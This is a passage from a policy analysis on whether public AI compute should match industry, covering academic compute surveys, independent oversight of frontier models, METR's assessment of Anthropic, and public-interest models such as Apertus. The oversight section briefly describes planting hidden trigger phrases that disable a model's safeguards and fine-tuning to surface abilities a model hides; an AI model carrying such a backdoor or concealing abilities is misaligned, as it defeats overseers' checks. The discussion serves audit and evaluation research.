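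Those figures show who trains large models, but not whether the findings reach the public. Besiroglu and colleagues examined this using a sample of 565 NeurIPS papers, 94 of which introduced a new model. Teams of academics released their code 81% of the time. A statistical model fitted to the sample implies a rate of about 49% for teams entirely from industry. This estimate is rough because there were only 94 papers, and it covers only work that companies chose to publish.

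Publishing helps companies attract recruits and impress investors, and releasing a model encourages outsiders to improve it and build on it. Barnett could do his study only because Meta and DeepSeek had described their training in detail. But a description of how to train a better model is very valuable to competitors, and companies gain little from publishing failed runs. The claim that companies will not publish is therefore about right for methods that currently give a company its lead, but too strong for large-scale training in general. Companies also have an interest in what outsiders learn about the safety of their products, which raises questions of independence as well as science.

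If Hyperdimensional is right that companies have already tried most academic ideas, a public frontier run would often rediscover something that a few hundred people in California know. That could still be worthwhile, because other scientists could then examine and use the result. But governments would be paying for a whole experiment in order to publish a known result, and they might get the same information much more cheaply by persuading or requiring companies to disclose it.

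### Would more compute produce the answers?

Not all researchers regard compute as their main problem. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of people who had published from US institutions at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, or who worked on AI in industry. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who finished it worked in universities.

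Ninety per cent of the respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of the project that they thought had contributed most to their field. Fewer gave that rating to large amounts of compute (52%) or unique data (51%). If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and about a fifth would first buy compute. They had abandoned or rejected projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute. Academics and industry researchers reported using similar numbers of GPU-hours (hours on a graphics processing unit, the usual AI chip) for their most compute-intensive project, although the academics may have had slower chips.

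Respondents who already used more compute worried more about having enough to contribute in future, and academics who used the most worried most. Heavy users were also more likely to name compute as an important reason for leaving a university. Gelles and colleagues conclude that providing compute without more skilled people and data could widen the gap between heavy users and everyone else.

This survey should be read with caution. The researchers collected most of the answers in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and the 533 respondents came from a pool of about 31,000. People also choose research that they have enough compute to do. One respondent wrote that they deliberately picked projects that a lack of compute would not block, and that there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Such a person will report no shortage, even if a bigger machine would have led them to a more important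 question. The survey therefore shows what limits the research people now do, but provides little evidence about research that nobody has attempted.

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed a smaller group two years later and found more dissatisfaction. Fifty academics at 35 institutions replied in April 2024. They had heard about the survey by word of mouth, on Twitter or through university chat channels, so the sample was not representative. They could typically use four GPUs for days at a time, though some waited two or three days for access. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. Only 17% ran pretraining experiments, on models with fewer than a billion parameters, while 70–80% used their GPUs for tasks such as running models, adapting existing ones and training small ones.

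The same researchers then measured how much pretraining such hardware allows. Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. With better software settings, four A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100) could train it in 18 days, and four H100s in eight. A seven-billion-parameter version would take eight H100s about a month. For the typical respondent, then, a second machine with eight good chips would make whole categories of experiment possible. It would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the experiments wouldn't need a frontier cluster.

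The form in which researchers receive compute may matter too. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) examined 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited at least one of 590 AI models. They used language models to classify whether each paper only mentioned a model, used one unchanged, or extended one by retraining or building on it, and to extract funding details from the acknowledgements. They then compared the papers, controlling for year, field, length, funder type and whether any author worked in industry.

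| Support acknowledged in the paper | Extends a model | Works with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or time on a research machine | +1.1 points | +1.1 points |
| Company credits | no detectable difference | −3.8 points |
| Public funding only, compared with none identified | +4.7 points | +5.0 points |

The differences are in percentage points. Among papers with no identified funding or other support, about 13% extended a model and 82% worked with an open-weight one. The contrast between hardware and credits may arise because a researcher with time on a machine can run any model on it, while a credit works only on one company's platform.

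These are associations, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan present them as such. The choice of project may determine the type of support, since researchers who already plan to study GPT-4 have good reason to apply for OpenAI's credits, and those who plan to build a model have good reason to ask for machine time. Only 940 papers acknowledged credits. The difference in open-weight use halves after allowing for model size, and among papers with complete information on authors' countries it shrinks to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The hardware category also combines public supercomputers with donations from companies. At most, the study gives public programmes a modest reason to offer machine time instead of vouchers. It does not show that larger allocations lead to better science, and it did not examine anything close to a frontier run.

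Trišović and Sivaloganathan also found that papers with an industry co-author were 2.7 points more likely to extend a model, even after allowing for funding and acknowledged compute. They suggest that industry co-authors bring engineering know-how, though the link was clear only in computer science. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly note that large training runs need specialists in distributed computing and engineers who can deal with failing hardware. PhD students, by contrast, usually work alone or in small teams. According to Klyman and colleagues, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020 went into industry, where a research scientist at a company such as Meta earns about three times a computer science professor's salary. They argue that access to compute also draws people to companies, so a large public cluster might help keep some of them in academia. But the cluster would need permanent engineering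 staff, because otherwise only the few academics who already have the most resources would be able to use it.

### Many modest allocations or a few very large runs

American policy advice points towards broad access. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, commissioned by NSF and published in November 2026, reviews the agency's computing, data, networks and software for research. The committee found that the number of researchers relying on these systems and the cost of hardware are both rising faster than public investment. It recommends partnerships with other federal agencies and with vendors, a higher status for computing within NSF, and a focus on what students and researchers most need but cannot get from their own institutions.

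A frontier cluster would certainly pass the second half of that test, since no university has one. It does badly on the first half, because so few researchers could make use of its scale. NSF has already been moving towards wider access, with a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs that will share compute and data through local partnerships.

Wider access would address a shortage. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions*, estimate that computing capacity has grown by about 18% a year at leading US universities, compared with 43% at national laboratories and 78% in industry. NSF's shared national machines also mainly serve the strongest institutions. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up 71% of these machines' users and used about three-quarters of the computing time.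 A very large machine reserved for a few projects would not help other researchers, and could leave them worse off if it absorbed the budget.

The table below converts different amounts of hardware into training compute, assuming the hardware runs at 40% of peak performance. Much of the scientifically interesting range lies between a university's own machine and a national cluster.

| Hardware | Time | FLOP | For comparison |
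|---|---|---|---|
| 4 H100s | 1 week | 10<sup>21</sup> | More than the typical academic in the 2024 survey could use |
| 384 H100s | 1 month | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Harvard University's whole purchase in 2023 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 month | 10<sup>24</sup> | Barnett's projected median for new pretraining methods in 2028 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1 month | 10<sup>25</sup> | The Swiss AI Initiative's shared resource for all Swiss universities |
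| 200,000 H100s | 100 days | 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Colossus in March 2025 |

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be less than 1% of the size of Colossus 2. With that cluster and the staff to run it, public researchers could test whether a method still works, or an ability persists, at scales up to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is ten thousand times the compute most academics can use now.

Supporters of frontier-scale public research can reply that counting researchers is the wrong way to set priorities. Particle physicists built the Large Hadron Collider to answer a few questions that no collection of smaller machines could. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that a couple of scale-dependent changes produced most of the gains in efficiency, one discovery at the largest scale could be worth more than thousands of papers on small models. It might also concern systems that very large numbers of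 people use long before academics without frontier-scale compute could study them.

However, a single hundred-day run on a cluster of 200,000 H100s would have to be worth more than all the work that separate research groups could do with the same chips in that time. If a government divided the chips among 2,000 groups, as in the earlier example, each group would have about 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP over the hundred days, enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens four times.

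A single frontier-scale training run would also yield only one observation, whereas physicists can repeat a collision billions of times in the same machine. To learn what caused an outcome, researchers need at least two runs that differ in one respect. A team given a frontier cluster for a hundred days would probably do better science with ten runs that each use a tenth of the compute than with one run that uses all of it. A cluster a tenth as large could do one of these smaller runs in a hundred days, or all ten in under three years.

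Researchers can make a great deal of progress with open-weight models and a few dozen chips on many of the problems that Hyperdimensional lists as urgent for public research, such as understanding how models work internally and making them easier to control. There is a good scientific case for public clusters of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is many times what the NAIRR pilot can offer but well below parity with industry. To justify the further increase of tenfold or more needed to reach parity, advocates would have to name an experiment that smaller runs cannot replace, that loses most of its value if it comes three years late, and whose result companies would not share.

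## Whether independent oversight needs a frontier cluster

Independent oversight means someone other than the developer checks what an AI system can do and how safe it is. One argument for parity is that a public body that cannot build frontier systems has to rely on what companies say about them. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about such systems. He wants universities and public-interest researchers to be able to test those claims without depending on the companies that make them.

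Marciniak does not ask for unlimited compute. To justify parity, the argument also needs the premise that some important claims can be checked only by building a comparable system. Suppose a company says that filtering its training data removed a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry. The most direct test would be to train the model twice, once with the filter and once without. The case for parity depends on how much of oversight requires tests like this.

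### The compute each task takes

Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word-sized piece of text) it reads or writes, and training takes about six. The table applies these rules to a trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter for every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so testing them takes less compute. The test sizes are illustrative, and the hardware runs at 40% of its peak speed.

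| Task | FLOP | H100s and time | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying: 10,000 questions and answers of 2,000 tokens each | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 16 for two hours | Answers to queries |
| Agent evaluations: 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 100 for six days | Answers to a great many queries |
| Examining internals: recording the model's activity over a billion tokens | 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 16 for four days | The parameters, or a way to run analyses on them |
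| Fine-tuning: ten versions, each on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 100 for two days | The parameters, or a way to retrain them |
| Test models: ten with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 for 24 days | Nothing |
| Repeating a full training run | 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 200,000 for 100 days | Data, code and settings |

In an agent evaluation, the model works through a long task by itself, reading files, running programs and correcting its mistakes, so one attempt can use thousands of times as many tokens as an ordinary question. Overseers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, to look for abilities that a model has but does not show, perhaps because its safety training taught it to refuse. They use test models to check how well they can find flaws. One team plants a flaw, such as a hidden phrase that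 switches off the model's safeguards, and another team tries to find it. If the second team usually fails, then its finding no flaw in a company's model is only weak evidence that the model has none.

Only the last task needs training on a frontier scale. Each of the others takes at most slightly more than a thousandth as much compute. The first two could take several times longer than the table suggests, because generating text usually achieves a lower share of peak speed than training does. A model ten times larger would multiply the first four figures by ten. With either correction, these tasks would still be far smaller than a full training run. A method that finds flaws in the small test models might miss flaws in a frontier model, but overseers can also plant flaws in a large open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which takes about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per version.

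Repeating a full run requires the company's recipe as well as the chips. A public laboratory without the recipe would produce a different model, which might not have the same flaws as the company's. An overseer with the recipe and copies of the model saved during training could repeat 1% of the run with 2,000 H100s in a hundred days and check whether the results agreed with the company's records. This check would not settle a causal claim, such as the one about filtered data. To test that claim, the overseer would have to compare smaller models, whose results are hard to extrapolate to larger ones, or pay for two very large runs.

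But evaluation requires more and more compute. Companies can run far more copies of a model, for far longer, than an outside tester can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who puts the difference at something like 10,000-fold. That figure is a guess, but a tester with a small compute budget may still miss abilities that appear only when the model has a great deal of time to work. If all 1,000 agent attempts in the table used 10,000 times as many tokens, the evaluation would take 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than a quarter of the full training run.

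At that level, evaluation would need as many chips as a frontier cluster has, but the attempts, like other inference, can run on scattered machines, which an overseer could rent for a few weeks a year. The overseer could also make fewer attempts. One attempt at 10,000 times the usual length would take 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 1,000 H100s for six days. A handful of such attempts could show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Rising costs therefore strengthen the case for a large evaluation budget much more than the case for parity.

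### What an outsider can see

Computing power does not help an overseer examine a closed model until the company grants access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its parameters, and permits fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation, and the company's own test results.

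Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny sample of a model's possible inputs and will probably miss a failure triggered by one unusual phrase. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output, and use them to search for failures instead of guessing. Black-box auditors also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so they may attribute safe behaviour to the model when it comes from a filter. And a developer that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

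*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the system people use, the same tests work on models with different designs, and the company takes fewer security risks than it would by giving access to the model's internals. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since black-box testing can be necessary without being sufficient. Their paper reviews methods and does not compare auditors with different access on the same flawed models, so it does not measure how many more problems deeper access would reveal. Its reasons for deeper access are still persuasive, especially for rare failures and for models that a company has trained to do well on known tests.

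Overseers can get deeper access to a model without public hardware. Casper and colleagues describe de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. The model can stay on the company's machines, which can also do the computation. A public cluster would help an overseer analyse the results, practise on open-weight models and build test models. The overseer would need it to examine a closed model only if the company handed over the parameters, which companies resist because anyone who stole them would have the model.

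Companies have been giving outside evaluators more access, at least to those they choose. Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR got this access without having a frontier cluster, but the access was voluntary and the companies could refuse it in future.

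### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Later that year METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took eleven weeks, from August to October, and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with employees. Anthropic supplied measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

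METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

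This is good evidence for the view that access matters more than chips. A small team with no training cluster of its own reached a finding that mattered to governments, and a cluster could hardly have helped. A public laboratory can measure how fast its own models improve, but it needs Anthropic's records to learn how fast Anthropic's do. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could still explain the figures as a single jump, but that the unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

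With private records, METR could also check Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

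An earlier review shows that outsiders can reject a company's reasoning without building anything. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and vague questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". It judged the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because its own tests of the model supported it.

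The autumn assessment also gives supporters of public capacity considerable evidence. Anthropic was entitled to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks that might slow research. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

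Elected representatives, like the public, have been denied the unredacted text. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused a House of Commons committee's request for it. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title the same day, 4 December. He argued that reasons for not publishing commercial secrets do not justify refusing to share them with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

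A state laboratory that trained frontier models could give the committee some of this information from its own work, including estimates of its progress in algorithms and where its research got stuck. The committee could then judge whether METR's conclusions were plausible for the industry in general. But the laboratory might be using quite different methods from Anthropic, and the committee could not use its figures to check whether Anthropic had described itself accurately. The state could oblige Anthropic to release records if it had a legal power to demand them, but not by owning chips. Mowshowitz recommends that the US Congress subpoena the company.

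Both camps are therefore partly right. METR's experience shows that outsiders can learn a great deal from records, but also that a company which grants access voluntarily can control what everyone else learns. The remedy for that control is mainly legal. The case for a cluster is stronger where a government cannot compel companies to grant access, for example because they are in another country. The government's own models would then be among its few sources of evidence about frontier-scale systems.

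### Learning to judge by building

Supporters of a public frontier laboratory also reply that access is wasted on people who do not understand what they are looking at. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know which measurements to request, or may mistake a common fault for an alarming one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise among the things evaluators need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, believes expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If only companies train frontier models, nearly everyone with first-hand experience of training them will have worked for one of those companies.

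Other fields separate judging from building. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in AI companies, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors do not need to run a bank, but they can rely on established accounting rules, while Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted standards for auditing AI. An overseer who has to invent the tests must understand the system more deeply than one who applies a settled procedure.

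This is a good reason for overseers to train models, but a weaker reason for them to train the largest ones. A team that completes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on 10,000 H100s will have dealt with failing chips, unstable training and misleading test scores. It will not have seen problems that arise only at larger scales, and those may be the ones that matter most in a new frontier model. If the team had access to company engineers and records, it could learn about some of these problems, and it would at least know what to ask. Scientists could use the same machines for most of the year.

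The shortage of staff is more immediate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has too few people. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic admitted a team of six to its offices in October. More evaluators, unlike another 100,000 chips, would have let a team of two and a half people read more records or interview more engineers during those eleven weeks. Public bodies must compete with better-paying companies to hire evaluators.

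### Conflicts of interest

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, but it accepted free tokens for the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR acknowledges on its website that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. An evaluator that relies on such support may hesitate to offend its suppliers, much as academics who rely on company credits may choose projects that suit the company's platform. Public compute can remove part of this dependence quite cheaply. A hundred or so chips running an open-weight model could do much of the data analysis, and a government could pay the market price for queries to closed models.

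METR has other ties to AI companies that don't involve compute. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also work. He argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

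Public bodies also face conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. Officials first tried to manage the conflict by excluding him from decisions that might benefit the company. He resigned as chair in September 2026, four days after the job became public, and the science minister, McDonald (2026), let him stay until November under tighter restrictions. A public frontier laboratory might reduce such conflicts a little by giving experts somewhere else to do advanced work, but rules on outside jobs, shareholdings and waiting periods would address them more directly.

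A government that builds frontier models also acquires a conflict of interest. If its inspectors found a dangerous flaw after it had spent tens of billions on a cluster and promised voters a national model, delaying the model would embarrass the ministers who funded it. A strict safety rule for companies would also apply to the government's own project. The United States had this problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave regulation to a separate agency, largely because critics thought promotion had weakened its safety work.

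A government could likewise put its AI laboratory and its inspectors in separate institutions, with separate budgets and chiefs. But the more it separates them, the less the inspectors learn from building models, which was the reason for giving overseers a frontier cluster. Moving staff between the two would spread the knowledge but also bring back some of the divided loyalty. An inspectorate would avoid most of this conflict if it had its own cluster of a few thousand chips and trained models only for tests, never releasing them. It could do every task in the table except repeat a full training run.

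## Whether public-interest models must be trained at the frontier

A public-interest model has public or non-profit backing and is meant for uses or values that the market serves poorly. Its supporters often call it a "public option", a service that the state offers alongside private ones, like public libraries alongside bookshops. Building one requires public compute to match industry's largest clusters only if the model has to be nearly as good as the best commercial ones. If it can be useful while years behind them, a few thousand chips may be enough.

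### The argument for a public option

In *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (Schneier on Security, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the US government fund and direct the building of reusable models. They do not trust a few technology companies with systems that people will consult about nearly everything. They also expect a public model to help small businesses and charities build their own applications. They put the computing cost of a competitive model at more than $100 million per training run, which a government could afford. They do not ask for a public cluster, because they think the state can leave chips and data centres to the private sector.

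In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal call for public data centres, public models and technical staff inside government, and for regulating AI companies much like public utilities. They argue that relying on a few dominant companies with unregulated market power is a security risk for the United States. They consider the NAIRR too small and not truly public.

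*Public AI*, a white paper by the Public AI Network (2024), sets three conditions for a public system: everyone can use it free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over it, and its funding is secure enough that no private owner can later close it off. The paper warns that AI companies could lock customers in and then raise prices, as it says search engine and app store owners have done. It predicts that a cheap, high-quality public provider would make the large companies behave fairly.

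These texts rely on three claims: that companies neglect some languages, uses and values; that dependence on a few companies is dangerous; and that a public model would restrain those companies' prices and conduct. These claims justify parity with industry only if we also assume that few people will use a public model unless it is close to the frontier. Schneier and Sanders do not believe this. They accept that public AI might be of lower quality and improve more slowly, and think wider access would make up for this. The Public AI Network comes closer to the assumption, since it thinks a public provider must be a good one.

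### What public projects have built

Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, is among the best-documented public-interest models. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the team decided to build a model when Switzerland launched Alps, a public supercomputer with about 11,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 of these chips. The main run took about 6 million chip-hours and 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. They estimate that with the early faults fixed, 4,096 chips could complete the run in about 90 days.

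The team published the model's final parameters and intermediate versions, along with its training code and data-preparation scripts, so outsiders can check how it made the model. It used only openly available text. It removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even if the pages were collected before the site opted out. It also changed the training objective so that the model rarely repeats its training text word for word.

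South Korea has relied more on companies. Its science ministry backs several consortia that build national models, and eliminates some of them at each stage. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the telecoms company's first entry, a model with 519 billion parameters, of which about 33 billion are active for any one token. SK Telecom trained the model on about 10 trillion tokens, and the usual six operations per active parameter per token give

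6 × (33 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (10 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The company had budgeted for 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming that 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips would run for 75 days. It bought the chips itself, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects kept by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. A.X K1 therefore had public backing but used private compute.

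The table compares these models and two later Korean ones with xAI's Grok 4, whose training run Epoch AI lists as the largest known. The Korean totals come from the formula above.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.3% |
| A.X K1 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.4% |
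| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.3% |
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 100% |

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, Apertus was 2.7 years behind Grok 4 in training compute, and A.X K1 was 3.4 years behind. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so some training runs since Grok 4 may well have been larger.

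SK Telecom's second model was better than its first, but not because of more compute. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on about 15% fewer tokens with the same number of active parameters, and credits better data for much of the gain. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that the average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32.2 percentage points. Still, SK Telecom had collected about 16 trillion tokens and had only enough compute to train on half of them.

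Most governments attempt less than Switzerland or South Korea. The CNAS index, updated in August 2026, covers 185 projects, of which 59% build infrastructure, 32% build or adapt models, and 9% build datasets. Of about 63 model projects, 25 disclose that they started from an existing model, 14 of them from Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects were training models from scratch below the frontier in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. CNAS judges that only a handful of countries have the compute, data, talent and capital to build a competitive frontier model.

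### Languages and values that companies neglect

The claim of neglect is well supported for small languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most open models cover one language or a few widely used ones, and that even those with the broadest coverage trained on about a tenth as many languages as Apertus. Apertus's training data include 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text is not in English. But the team trained the model to converse in only 149 languages and tested it in 94, so 1,811 is a poor measure of how many it can use well.

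Korean is a harder case. The Korean company Upstage built Solar Open 2 for tasks such as producing office documents in Korean. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model essentially the same score on a test of this work as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model more than six times as large. That is impressive for a model trained with less than a five-hundredth of Grok 4's compute. But it also means that a Chinese company's general-purpose model already does Korean office work about as well, without any Korean subsidy.

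Even where companies neglect a language, a government can often take an open-weight model and train it further on local text, which CNAS notes costs a fraction as much as training one from scratch. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project has done this with Apertus and several other models for Southeast Asian languages. Good text in the language is often the scarce resource, yet dataset projects make up the smallest part of the CNAS index.

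If a company trained a model on text whose owners had objected, further training does not undo that, so the Apertus team had to start from scratch. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore says his group chose Apertus partly because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model. This is a sound reason for a public body to carry out a complete training run, but not for the run to be enormous. Excluding text whose owners object also becomes more difficult as models grow, because larger models need more text.

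### Dependence on a few suppliers

Governments still rely on foreign companies for their public projects. CNAS finds that more than three-fifths of national infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of all infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, though some of these projects may not have named their suppliers. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies becomes dependent on American hardware instead.

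Relying on a model hosted by a foreign company is more dangerous than relying on foreign chips. If the company cuts off access, every service built on the model stops that day, whereas chips already installed keep working for years after Nvidia stops selling to a country. A large public cluster therefore protects against a sudden cut-off, but so does a much smaller one that runs downloaded copies of open-weight models such as Llama, because Meta cannot withdraw a copy that a ministry has stored.

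Meta could stop releasing new versions, though, and the stored copies would slowly become obsolete. A government can prepare for this by keeping a team in practice with training runs the size of Apertus. If foreign releases ended, the country would be a few years behind, but most public services could tolerate that. Publicly controlled models would also depend on the government of the day.

### Whether a public model would restrain companies

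A public model can hold down a company's prices only as far as customers see it as a substitute. Suppose a public model translates a page for 1 cent, and a company's better model saves customers 2 cents a page in human corrections. The company can charge up to 3 cents before customers would save money by switching. If the public model were as good, the limit would be 1 cent. A lagging public model therefore restrains prices for easy tasks, where the difference in quality is worth little, but hardly restrains them for difficult ones.

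Open-weight models already put some limit on what companies can charge, because any cloud company can offer them and competition keeps the price close to the cost of running them. If an open-weight model also costs 1 cent a page and saves 1.5 of those 2 cents, the company can charge no more than 1.5 cents whether or not the public model exists. A new public model lowers the limit only if it is better or cheaper to run than the best open-weight model for the task. According to Ibrahim, the original 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus is well behind open-weight models of similar size on the Apertus team's own benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning. It can therefore have little effect on what companies charge for those tasks.

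The Public AI Network expects public developers to influence the industry's conduct by setting standards that companies adopt or governments impose. This could work even if few people use the public models. Apertus shows that a team can collect 15 trillion tokens while respecting website owners' wishes, so companies can no longer call that impossible, though they can still say that the restriction makes models worse. Teo agrees that fully open developers must forgo some data and that this hurts performance. Apertus also had far less compute than the leading models, so its scores do not show how much of the gap comes from the missing data. Researchers could measure that by training pairs of small models with and without the excluded text.

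Schneier and Sanders consider having the government buy or license private models, which would be cheaper, but reject this because the public would gain no detailed insight into how companies train them and no control over the training. Apertus provides both with about 1% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their objection therefore supports public training, though not necessarily at the frontier.

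### The cost of serving a model

A public model meant to restrain companies must also be able to serve the customers who leave them, and a training cluster doesn't provide that capacity. If ten million people each asked a public model ten questions a day, and each exchange took 2,000 tokens, the service would process 200 billion tokens a day. At two operations per active parameter per token, A.X K1 would need about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a day, and after 150 days the service would have used as much compute as its training did.

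A model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the active parameters from memory. This leaves their arithmetic units idle much of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many people at once. The table assumes the chips average 10% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour. The last row is a hypothetical frontier model with ten times as many active parameters as A.X K1. It also uses ten times as many tokens per exchange, because it reasons at length before answering.

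| Model | H100s needed on average | Cost per year | Cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 | 1,500 | $27 million | $3 |
| Apertus 70B | 3,200 | $57 million | $6 |
| Hypothetical frontier model | 150,000 | $2.7 billion | $270 |

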